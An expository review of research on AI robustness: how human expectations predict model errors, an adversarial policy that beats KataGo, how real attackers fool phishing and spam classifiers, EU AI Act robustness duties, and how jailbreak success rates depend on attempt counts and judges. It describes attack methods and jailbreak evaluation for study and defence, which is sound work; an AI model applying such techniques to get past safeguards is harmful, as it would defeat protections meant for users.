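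Suppose each right answer adds 1 to a model's score and each mistake subtracts c. Model A scores 50, and model B scores 80 − 20c. If c is 0.5, model B is better, with a score of 70. If c is 10, model B scores −120. Yet model B answers every question that model A can answer, so it would do at least as well on any fixed list. An accountant who knew its weakness could give it the other 70 questions and get 70 right answers with no mistakes.

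The harm a mistake would do also determines how confident a user should be before relying on a model. Suppose a correct answer gains the user 1 and a mistake loses c. If the user thinks an answer will be right with probability b, the expected gain is b − c(1 − b), which is positive only if b is above c/(1 + c). This threshold is 50% when c is 1 and 99% when c is 99.

Vafa and colleagues looked for this effect in eight models, the most capable of which was GPT-4. Nobody in this part of the study chose any questions. The researchers sampled 500 pairs of questions at random, used BERT to estimate what people would believe, and gave each model the score

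y · b + c(1 − y)(1 − b),

where y is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 otherwise. They then divided the total by the highest one possible. A model does well if people would trust it on the questions it gets right and distrust it on those it gets wrong. When a mistake cost 1, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569, and a much weaker model, Alpaca 7B, had the worst, 0.466. When a mistake cost 99, GPT-4 had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca had the best, 0.392.

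At a cost of 99, nearly all the weight is on the questions a model gets wrong. The scores therefore imply that people would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on the questions it got wrong, compared with 61% for Alpaca. People have more reason to be confident in a model that is usually right, and some of that confidence carries over to the questions it gets wrong.

The reversal can happen in principle, but this experiment is weak evidence of how much it matters in practice. The gap is about one percentage point, and BERT estimated the beliefs. The score also counts every question, although someone who insisted on 99% confidence would probably have given these models very few questions.

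### Whether errors fall where people expect difficulty

A model would be easy to use safely if it got everything right up to some level of difficulty and failed only above it. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families for this pattern. The models answered questions on addition, anagrams, geography, science, and practical tasks such as rearranging a timetable. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty from features such as the number of letters in an anagram, then converted the estimate to the percentage of people that survey participants would expect to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, and a seven-letter anagram scored 50.

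Nearly all the models did worse as the expected difficulty rose, so people's expectations were a useful guide. But the models made mistakes at almost every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy even on the easiest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly in questions of medium and high difficulty. In science, however, GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

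However, a model that failed the simplest geography questions was not necessarily failing at something people find easy, since even a question about the area around Toronto had a difficulty of 92. The anagrams and sums are better evidence because some of them are simple.

Zhou and colleagues also counted how often a model avoided a question, for instance by declining to answer. Models that developers had trained further to follow instructions, often using human feedback, avoided far fewer questions and gave more right answers, but also more wrong ones. In a hypothetical case, an older model might get 30 questions out of 100 right, avoid 50 and get 20 wrong, while a newer one gets 60 right and 40 wrong, doubling both the accuracy and the number of wrong answers a user has to catch. The models also did not reliably avoid more questions as difficulty rose.

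Human checking did not make up for this, because participants often accepted the models' wrong answers, even on questions they could see were hard. Only easy sums and a somewhat wider range of anagrams came close to being safe, because people can check those answers quickly.

### Results from newer models

The 2024 study left out models that reason at length before answering, which are now standard. In a companion document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues list dozens of similar failures by newer models, including the early reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such failures still happened, but not how often.

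Later studies using different tests found that people and models tend to find the same questions hard. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) uses 160 problems about finding the best explanation. People were right 48.7% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got wrong, and 84.6% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models got right.

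The match between what people find hard and what models find hard is far from complete. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) used 339 mathematics questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, with failure rates from very large numbers of test takers. These rates explained 27% of the variation in the models' average accuracy from question to question when the models answered immediately, and only 18% when they could reason first. Reasoning sometimes made answers worse, as it did for one model on 11 of 204 of the easier questions, which it usually got right without reasoning and wrong with it.

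Models with similar overall accuracy can also differ in where they improve. In the exam study, Claude Sonnet 4 and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, reached comparable accuracy. Relative to the test takers, reasoning helped Sonnet 4 slightly more on easy questions and Sonnet 4.5 much more on hard questions.

The best models now make few errors for people to predict on a test like this. Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4%, or about two mistakes in 339 questions, so on this exam at least, it is reliable at nearly every level of difficulty.

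That does not hold for every subject. People found the visual tasks from July 2026 easy, but the best models mostly failed them. In word puzzles, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed some words, including "data" and "papa", over 92% of the time, although more than 80% of people found them. Models can also do surprisingly well on puzzles that people get wrong. In *The Shared Word* (2026), a study of Dutch word puzzles, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three human judgements had got wrong.

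The main result of the 2024 study therefore holds in a weaker form. How hard people find a question still predicts models' errors, but only loosely, and whether there is a safe range of difficulty depends on the subject. The exam study cannot show whether newer models have become better at declining questions they cannot answer, because it marks every answer as either correct or incorrect.

### A superhuman Go program that loses to weak players

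*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) showed that KataGo, which plays the board game Go far better than any person, can lose to an opponent who loses to amateurs. Anyone who has seen KataGo beat professionals would expect it to win against such an opponent.

Researchers trained an attacking program by having it play against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its parameters, and its training used about 14% as much computing as KataGo's. It won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but amateurs easily beat the attacker. The attack used only legal moves, not small changes to a normal input. It led the game into unusual positions in which KataGo misjudged whether a large group of its own stones was safe. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until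 shortly before it lost the group.

People could use the weakness too. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from records of the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a KataGo bot without a computer's help. Letting KataGo search longer reduced its losses but did not stop them. The attacker still won 72% of games when KataGo examined ten million possibilities per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

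Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already begun adding positions from the attack to the program's training games. The researchers ran nine rounds of training an attacker and then retraining KataGo to resist it. They also built a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the original type caused the vulnerability.

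| Defence | Games lost to earlier attackers | Games lost to a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from the attack | None to the original attacker | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | A few per cent | 42% |
| Different type of network | 2.5% to the original attacker | 78% |

The new attackers faced programs that searched 65,536 possibilities per move, so these losses were not the result of brief searches. Most of the attacks that worked reliably were variations on the original one. People find the variations similar and equally easy to counter, but a program trained against one could still lose to another.

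The defences did make attacks harder. One new attacker was trained with about 5% of the computing used for the program from the nine rounds. It won 81% of games against that program when the program searched 512 possibilities per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. The newest version of KataGo they tested dates from May 2024.

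Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not rescue it by taking over some of its decisions. An imagined observer who knows everything chooses which decisions to hand over, and the system fails if there is any point at which the person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a substantially better result. The person therefore does not have to play better than KataGo in general or foresee its mistakes. Agreement with human moves would be a useless measure of KataGo's robustness, because its ordinary moves are better than a person's. None of the tested programs was human-robust, since an amateur who took over at the right moment could counter the attacks virtually every time.

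### Limits of human expectation as a standard

A model may not need to fail in the way a person would. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool attempting ten diagrams. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 cents when they were on hard ones, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

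Anthis and colleagues suggest that people care how clearly they can see a tool's limits, as well as whether those limits match what they expected. A calculator is nothing like a person, but people rely on it because they know what it can do. The diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to notice. A model whose failures followed no visible pattern might put people off more.

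People's expectations also differ. Vafa and colleagues model an average person, and most participants in Zhou and colleagues' study were not experts. A chemist and a novice may draw opposite conclusions from the same answer about chemistry, so a model could meet the standard for one and not the other. The definition of human-robustness has the same gap, because it leaves open whether "ordinary skill" means a beginner's, an amateur's or a professional's.

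Expectations also change with experience. Early language models failed at simple sums so regularly that few people used them for arithmetic, and the failures did little harm. Once later models could add very long numbers, people began to trust them, and an occasional wrong sum became a serious problem. If robustness is judged against users' expectations, a model that never changes can become more robust as its users learn its weaknesses. That makes sense for someone deciding whether to use the model today, but it makes comparisons between years difficult. Comparisons become even harder if expectations also define failure. A survey in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes a failure as an AI agent violating its user's expectations, so a user who expects little will record few failures.

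Like stability, the standard gives useless models high scores if it is used alone. A model that always fails is perfectly predictable, and nobody will rely on it for a task that it then fails. Predictability therefore has to be measured together with how much the model can do.

On tasks beyond human ability, there may be no human answer to compare with. Go avoids this problem because its rules determine the winner, even when no person could have found the best move. Mathematics often does too, since a computer can check a formal proof. But nobody can check a forecast of a new law's effects over thirty years in time. Even in Go, human-robustness covers only mistakes that a person could have avoided. A loss from a position that no person would have handled better does not count against the program, however easily an attacker can create that position.

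Tseng and colleagues therefore add two measures that do not depend on human judgement. One is how much computing it takes to train an attacker that wins a given share of games. The other is how quickly a program's results against an attacker improve as the program gets more time to compute. Both apply to systems of any strength, but they still need a rule for deciding who won.

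## Deployed systems: what attackers do and what the law requires

People who attack a deployed system usually want a practical result, such as getting an advertisement into an inbox or unlocking a stolen phone, and seldom care about the wrong label itself. Gilmer and colleagues argue that research on adversarial inputs should start from attackers like these if its purpose is security. In 2018 they counted more than fifty papers on defences that allowed the attacker only bounded perturbations to a randomly chosen input. Many of these papers gave security as their motive, but they only occasionally mentioned a real attack and almost never discussed one at length.

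These rules fix several things that vary between real attacks. The attacker does not choose the starting input, although a spammer can start from any message or from none. The defender must first commit to a model that has to withstand every later attack, while the developers of a spam filter can retrain on last week's spam. If attackers had to choose a method before seeing the model, their inputs would follow a fixed pattern and the defender could train on examples of it.

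### Five ranges of permitted input

Gilmer and colleagues sort attacks by what the attacker is free to submit, and they looked for a realistic case of each kind.

| Range | What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that people cannot tell it from the original | None found |
| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Pirated video |
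| Non-suspicious input | Anything that would seem real to a person | A disguise that fools a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries a certain message or function | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A video pirate wants to stream a pay-per-view boxing match without being detected by software that recognises copyrighted broadcasts. The stream must still show the match, but it need not look like the original. Viewers also want the stream to get through, so they will put up with cropping, a wide border or a recording of somebody's television screen. Similarly, someone who posts compromising pictures to humiliate a particular person must keep that person recognisable.

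In the face-recognition case, a group of banned people wants to get any one member into a building. The guards do not know the members' faces, but they make sure everyone's face is visible and watch for odd behaviour. Any member can try, in any disguise that passes for a real face, so the disguise does not have to resemble one particular original face.

Spammers often have no original input to modify. Some create an advertisement from scratch as an image so that a filter cannot easily read the text. Malware authors can rewrite any part of a program as long as it still does its damage. Many already encrypt the harmful part and vary the code that decrypts it. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone has even more freedom, because nobody is watching what the thief holds up to the camera.

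Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case in which the attacker needed a change that people could not detect, though they left open that one might turn up later. A less noticeable attack is often better for the attacker, since it may work for longer or be easier to deny. But an attacker who cannot make an undetectable change will use a visible one or start from a different input.

A realistic threat model makes the set of inputs more relevant, but the labelling oracle must still decide whether a cropped video shows the match, or whether a garbled message advertises something.

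### Easier ways to cause the same error

The most common example in the papers was a stop sign subtly altered to make a self-driving car misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply with a photograph of a knocked-over stop sign. Knocking a sign down takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. The car's designers have to deal with such problems even without an attacker, because signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear shirts with road signs printed on them. A classifier that resists tiny changes but misreads ordinary signs more often is not obviously an improvement.

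Other examples have the same weakness. A driver could in theory design a number plate that traffic cameras misread, but a person may review the photograph, so a spray that overexposes the plate would work better. Someone trying to pass a checkpoint with both a camera and a guard would prefer a good prosthetic mask to patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

In the simplest attack, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier, because it tends to lower accuracy on unaltered inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures, so an attacker would need to try about 16 random pictures, on average, to find an error. The best ordinary model misclassifies 0.5%, so the attacker would need about 200.

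Gilmer and colleagues also tested a content-preserving attack on the MNIST digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained, which nobody had yet broken under its own rules. They changed only the background pixels, leaving the digit easy to read, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test they drew a straight line across the image at a random angle, which usually fooled the classifier within about six tries and required no knowledge of how it worked. A larger radius would not have solved the problem, because the altered backgrounds were so far from the originals in pixel distance that a radius large enough to include them would also have included other digits.

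Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagreed with the others on one point. They suspected that a model with more errors overall must be easier to attack. Goodfellow thought it mattered more whether attackers can find an error easily, repeat it and use it against other models, and recommended choosing a model by estimating how often attackers will be present. If a share p of the inputs comes from attackers, then

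accuracy = (1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack.

If the ordinary CIFAR-10 model gets everything wrong under attack, the robust one is 5.9 points less accurate on clean images (93.6% against 99.5%) and 75.28 points more accurate under attack. The robust model is then the better choice if p is above 5.9/(5.9 + 75.28), or about 7%, assuming that all errors are equally bad and that attackers stay within a radius of 8/255. Attackers who submit unaltered images would do better against the robust model at any value of p.

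### What companies and incident reports show

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence on how people attack real systems. It cites a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants did not know how to answer questions about adversarial attacks and worried mainly about tampering with training data. In 2022, another team asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures, and the general response was "Why do so?"

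Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, gave an economic reason. Computing an adversarial example is cheap, but building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious feature in common is expensive. Plenty of ordinary attacks already got past detection, so Berlin saw no reason to prioritize adversarial examples. Surveys and remarks like these show what companies worry about, but they are poor evidence of what attackers do, because a company that never looks for an attack is unlikely to notice it.

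Real systems also contain much more than a classifier. At Facebook, where one of the study's co-authors worked, someone posting spam had to get past four layers of defence:

1. **Automation:** is a script or bot acting?
2. **Access:** is the account fake or stolen?
3. **Activity:** does the account behave as spammers do, for example by acting unusually fast?
4. **Application:** does the post itself contain something forbidden, such as nudity?

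The image classifiers that researchers usually attack are in the last of the four layers. The first layer blocks rapid, repeated queries, which many black-box attacks depend on, and blocked users usually cannot tell which layer caught them. A classifier's robust accuracy is therefore a poor estimate of how often spam gets through. The account gives no failure rates, so it does not show how well the layers work together.

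To find direct evidence of attacks, Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, which held over 1,600 reports in August 2022. A search for "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six. They then examined the logs of a commercial system that uses image classifiers to detect phishing pages, which are fake websites built to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system had marked 9,174 pages as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers reviewed about 4,600 of these pages, until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples.

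The attackers' methods were simple. They changed the style of the company's name in 25 of the 100 pages, blurred the logo in 23, and cropped the logo or other parts of the page in 20. Some pages left out the name or logo, and many combined several methods. Phishers have used such methods against text-reading software for decades. The other 4,500 or so pages were unlike anything in the classifier's training data, for instance because a company had a new logo, but they did not look like attacks on the classifier.

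The study shows that people do try to fool deployed classifiers and sometimes confuse them with large, visible changes. It is much weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The sample contained only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it excluded any page the detector confidently accepted as genuine. The researchers also picked out suspicious pages by eye, which is a bad way to find changes designed to be invisible. A blurred logo also looks the same whether the attacker guessed that blurring would work or calculated it. Apruzzese and colleagues accept this last point, noting that only the attacker could say which it was. In a 2023 talk, they answered the question in their title with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

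Case reports can therefore show that an attack happens, but a lack of reports cannot show that it doesn't, or how common it is. More recent papers have not supplied the missing evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients to evade network monitoring, but it cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others and adds no new incidents. Its reasons are plausible, since outsiders cannot see such a system's gradients and have few ways to query it. But Berlin's argument depends on costs, and the cost of building an attack tool has probably fallen since 2022 because AI models can now write much of the code.

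The effort an attack requires is hard to measure. In a 2021 competition that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages so that they looked the same but got past seven detectors. Four teams succeeded completely, and the organisers ranked them by how many queries they had sent to the detectors. The winners, a team of two, used 320 queries and finished on day 42. The third-placed contestant, who worked alone, used 608 but finished on day 12. The fourth team used 9,982, probably with an automated method that took little human effort. Elapsed time is also an imperfect measure, because the winners waited to see how others did.

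Few academic studies resemble these cases. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed all 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these papers, 63% used images, only 5% dealt with malware, phishing or network intrusion, and 20% ran experiments on a real system.

### Whether resistance to small changes is necessary

Carlini and colleagues give two reasons to study adversarial inputs even when there is no attacker. The first is to estimate how badly a system could fail by chance. If a determined adversary cannot make it fail, unforeseen accidents probably won't either. The second is to compare machines with people. A classifier that is more accurate than people on ordinary pictures can do worse than random guessing after small changes to those pictures, which suggests that it reaches its answers differently than people do. They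 want a threat model even for this kind of research.

Gilmer and colleagues would accept much of this. They think errors that an adversary finds are worth removing, and they mainly object to papers that claim to improve security. They also report that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant bounded perturbations as a toy problem, hoping its solution would carry over to harder ones. The best defences had instead directly optimised their scores on the toy problem, and they did not seem to resist other kinds of attack.

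Both groups therefore agree that resistance to small changes is not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues still consider it necessary in practice. Their reasoning is sound when a realistic attacker can submit every input the test allows and more, because the attacker can then use any test input that causes an error.

This argument holds only if the attacker can make the changes and the changes leave the correct answer the same. The first condition is doubtful for someone who can repaint a road sign but cannot set individual pixels in a car's camera. If the second condition fails, the test can count a right answer as an error.

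The second condition clearly fails for MNIST at a radius of 0.4, where people relabelled 88% of the digits that Tramèr and colleagues altered by hand. A model that agreed with people about every image would keep the original label on at most 12% of them, so the standard test would rate it as one of the worst. At this radius, resistance is unnecessary for robustness and incompatible with agreeing with people.

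For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the claim needs only a small correction. A perfect model might score somewhat below 100%, because of altered pictures like the 7.3% that Bartoldson and colleagues judged invalid. But their network also failed on altered versions of another 19% of the pictures, which the raters could still recognise. Those are real errors that anyone able to alter the pixels could exploit. For larger photographs, people usually kept the original label even after changes of 16/255, so it is reasonable to require resistance at the usual radius of 4/255.

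A system therefore needs to resist small changes only within a radius where the correct answer stays the same, and only against attackers who can make such changes. Carlini and colleagues' other reasons for testing robustness are limited in the same way. A test that allows changes of up to 8/255 per pixel estimates the worst case only for accidental changes that small, which excludes fog and fallen signs. A comparison with people is fair only if people still see the original object.

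### What European law requires

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, which can seriously affect people's safety or rights. These systems must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. The article does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as sorting job applications, and at 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, such as medical devices. It cites the late preparation of technical standards as one reason compliance had become harder than expected. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

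The Act uses "robustness" more narrowly than machine learning researchers do. Its robustness requirement is that a system be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, while its cybersecurity requirement covers attacks. The summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity, alongside tampering with training data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) connects the Act's "robustness" with performance under unplanned changes and its "cybersecurity" with performance under attack. A developer who reports only robust accuracy at a fixed radius would therefore address the cybersecurity duty but not the robustness duty.

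The division may also affect who checks what. According to Recital 77, an explanatory note preceding the Act's articles, some products can meet the cybersecurity duty by satisfying the EU's general cybersecurity rules for digital products, but they must still meet the accuracy and robustness duties separately.

The Act describes adversarial examples as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", the broad meaning that Goodfellow came to prefer. The input doesn't have to be a modified version of an original, stay within some distance of one, or escape people's notice, so a blurred logo on a phishing page counts. But the description doesn't define a mistake, so it leaves open whose judgement determines whether the model has made one.

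Other words in the article are just as vague. The Act gives no figure for an "appropriate" level, doesn't list the faults that a system must withstand, and doesn't explain how steady performance must be to count as "consistent". Nolte and colleagues examine such gaps to help people who write standards and benchmarks. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) treats the general wording as understandable in a law that covers every kind of AI system, but argues that it makes detailed standards necessary. Under the same article of the Act, the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

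American guidance has similar gaps. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) follows ISO, the international standards body, in defining robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, this gives a target but no domain and no tolerance. A model that is equally bad everywhere would satisfy it, so a separate definition of accuracy has to rule that model out. NIST, again following ISO, defines accuracy as closeness to the true values or to those "accepted as being true", which in effect assumes a labelling oracle. NIST's 2025 taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, and by the stage of a system's life at which they occur.

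### What a developer could measure

Several groups have tried to turn Article 15 into practical checks. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) finds eight separate requirements in it and treats inaccuracy, lack of robustness and vulnerability to attack as different sources of risk. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) suggests stress testing with extreme loads or unusual cases, monitoring for changes in the incoming data, and deliberately causing faults to see whether the system recovers. A checklist in Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15* includes a yes-or-no question about whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions, which a developer could answer yes to even if the tests went badly.

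For recruitment software, *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers a list of questions, such as which technical measures guarantee appropriate levels of accuracy and robustness, and whether the developer has looked for EU-approved benchmarks. Until such benchmarks exist, the developer has to propose the measurements. For a program that selects job applicants for interview, they might look like this:

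| Duty | Possible measurement | What the developer must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Agreement with experienced recruiters on new applications, separately for each type of job | Whose view counts when recruiters disagree |
| Robustness | Loss of accuracy when the same application arrives as a poor scan or in an unusual layout | Which variations to test and how large a loss to accept |
| Consistency | The same tests, repeated every few months on recent applications | How large a decline requires action |
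| Cybersecurity | Share of unsuitable applications that testers get selected, within a fixed number of hours and attempts | What the testers know and what they may change |

A claim based on these measurements could be precise enough to check. For example, the developer might state that agreement with recruiters falls by at most two percentage points when applications arrive as scans of a given quality. Whether a two-point drop is "appropriate" would depend on the probability and severity of harm from the extra mistakes, since the Act defines risk by both.

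The developer should also test changes that ought to alter the answer. If a job requires a driving licence, removing the licence from a suitable application should make the program reject it. A program that still selects the applicant has made an invariance error, but a test that checks only whether the answer stays the same would count this as a success. Removing a page may or may not change the correct answer, because the page might contain only hobbies or the applicant's sole relevant qualification. Somebody therefore has to decide, for each altered application, whether the correct answer has changed.

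## Language models: studies of what attack success rates measure

A language model answers in free text, so there is usually no single correct output to compare its answer with. A request for a letter of complaint, for example, has many acceptable answers. Studies of attacks on these models therefore tend to test whether an attacker can obtain something the model should not produce at all, such as instructions for making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards in this way. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which a judge decides that the attack worked. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another language model.

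### Why free text makes robustness harder to study

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the move from classifiers to language models has made the field's problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change produces the wrong label, whereas the success of a jailbreak depends on whether the output is "harmful", a word with no formal definition.

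The limit on the attacker's changes has no obvious equivalent for language models either. Researchers limited changes to pictures because the correct answer depends on the input. An attacker who replaces a picture of a cat with one of a dog and gets the answer "dog" has achieved nothing. Weapon instructions are unacceptable whatever the input, so most studies let the attacker submit anything. Some also let the attacker retrain the model, which would make no sense with a classifier because anyone could train it to be wrong. But harmful output doesn't always reveal a weakness, since an attacker who supplies a harmful passage and gets it back has learned nothing new.

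Test data is also hard to keep separate from training data, because language models are trained on much of the public internet, where the same passage may appear many times. As with image models trained on web pictures, outsiders often cannot tell whether a model's training data included a given test.

Strong attacks are harder to find for language models than for image models because words cannot be changed gradually, as pixel values can, and because nobody has a loss function for harm. When Rando and colleagues were writing, skilled people still found worse failures than automated searches did. Developers mostly train their models against known attacks, and they have no equivalent of a proof that covers every change to an input within a given radius.

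Evaluations usually rely on another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. This judge can make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it too. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can get a nearly perfect score, because the judge misses the same harmful outputs as the filter. Companies also update their models without notice, so a repeated test may measure a different system.

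Rando and colleagues discuss several objections to their view. Some researchers think the field has simply moved from toy problems to real ones. It could have limited attackers to adding a few words, much as it limited changes to pixels, but chose to study attackers without such limits. Others think jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than classification errors, because a language model can always refuse to explain how to build a bomb, while a classifier has to answer "guacamole" for guacamole but never for a cat. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms, including several answers that are each harmless alone. For many less extreme requests, context also determines whether an answer is acceptable.

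A company might instead add enough filters around its model to make failures rare. Rando and colleagues accept that this protects users, but they worry that outsiders cannot test complicated, secret systems properly. They also agree that newer models are generally harder to attack, though they see much less progress against the worst attacks than against typical ones.

Their case studies show why progress is hard to measure, but are weaker evidence that there has been none. They want researchers to keep reporting loosely defined failures, since a clear and serious weakness is worth knowing about. For scientific comparisons, they recommend narrower problems with exact definitions, even if these are less realistic.

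### What a success rate is meant to estimate

Suppose a new attack succeeds on 65% of requests and an older one on 40%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment and 40% on the old one are alive after three years. The figures describe what happened to those patients. To conclude that the new treatment is better, the results must also generalise to other patients, and survival must be the right thing to measure. Nobody would accept the comparison if one figure were for two years and the other for three.

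Chouldechova and colleagues say that a study of jailbreaks should first specify a threat model with three parts:

- **Success criterion:** a rule s(R, P) that gives 1 if response R to request P is undesirable and 0 otherwise.
- **Distribution of goals:** which harmful requests matter, and how much weight each one has.
- **Conditions:** what the attacker knows, has access to and can spend.

A study also needs an aggregation rule, which combines the results of several attempts into one result for each request. Together with the other things a study needs, this rule defines the true success rate being estimated.

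The success criterion has the same role as the labelling oracle. It might be an expert's ruling on whether a response breaks a company's policy. Researchers cannot get such a ruling for every response, so they use a judge instead. They also use a list of requests in place of the whole distribution of goals.

Comparing two attack success rates requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the true rates are worth comparing, which they are not if one attack had a single attempt and the other had hundreds. Measurement validity means that each reported rate accurately estimates the true one. An exact definition of success is not enough, because a study could precisely count every response containing the word "hibiscus" as unsafe without measuring how often the attack produced unsafe responses.

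An attack success rate can be invalid because of the requests used to measure it. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a list of 160 supposedly harmful requests on which models had "failed" 31% to 52% of the time with no attack. One request was for an explanation of how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work, which a model can give without breaking any reasonable policy. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable.

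### How extra attempts raise the rate

The most common attack success rate counts a request as broken if any of up to K responses passes the judge. For n requests, it is

ASR = (1/n) × (number of requests i for which J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for some attempt t ≤ K),

where qᵢ is the request, yᵢₜ is the response on attempt t, and J is the judge's verdict. As Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out, this is a share of requests, not of responses. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

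P(at least one success in K attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, although the attack has not become any better.

Papers also use "attack success rate" for other quantities. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists an average over all attempts, the share of requests broken by any attempt, and the share broken by any of several variants of an attack. Suppose an attack makes ten attempts at each of ten requests, succeeding once on each of six requests and never on the other four. Its rate is 6% by the first definition and 60% by the second. If another variant breaks two of the other four requests, the rate is 80% by the third.

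Chouldechova and colleagues found a mismatch in a published comparison that reported attack success rates of 89% for a new method and 31% for an older one. The older method was judged on one response per request, while the new one could pick the most promising of 392. A method with a 1% chance of success per response would produce at least one success in 392 responses about 98% of the time.

Even for a fixed number of attempts, an attack's success rate depends on how its chance of success varies across requests. Suppose an attack always works on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest. Its success rate is 20% whether it gets one attempt or 49. If each attempt instead has a 20% chance of working on any request, the rate is 20% after one attempt and almost 100% after 49. In an experiment with two models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-attempt rate stayed near 20% under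 most settings, while the rate for 49 attempts rose as the models' responses became more random.

A fair baseline therefore gives unaltered requests as many attempts as the attack gets. When Chouldechova and colleagues put each of the 160 requests to a 2023 model 50 times, 83% of them succeeded at least once. A large comparison had reported a success rate of 88% for the best of 17 attacks on that model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent strength may have come from repeated attempts.

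### One set of attacks under three judges

Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The simplest judge looks for phrases from a list of refusals and counts any response without one as a success. Another is a classifier trained on human preferences between responses. The third is a language model that follows StrongREJECT, a published set of scoring instructions. It rates how specific (s) and how convincing (c) a response is, each from 1 to 5, and calculates

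score = (1 − r)(s + c − 2)/8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A response rated 5 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores 0.75. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes.

One attack succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) according to the phrase list, 94 (62.7%) according to the classifier and 4 (2.7%) according to the StrongREJECT judge. It ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. The researchers read one model's 50 selected responses to this attack and found that 31 only rephrased the request, without refusing it or giving the attacker anything useful.

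For another attack, the classifier counted no successes, while the StrongREJECT judge counted 56 in 150. The classifier was therefore not consistently more lenient, and no single correction factor could convert one judge's rates into the other's.

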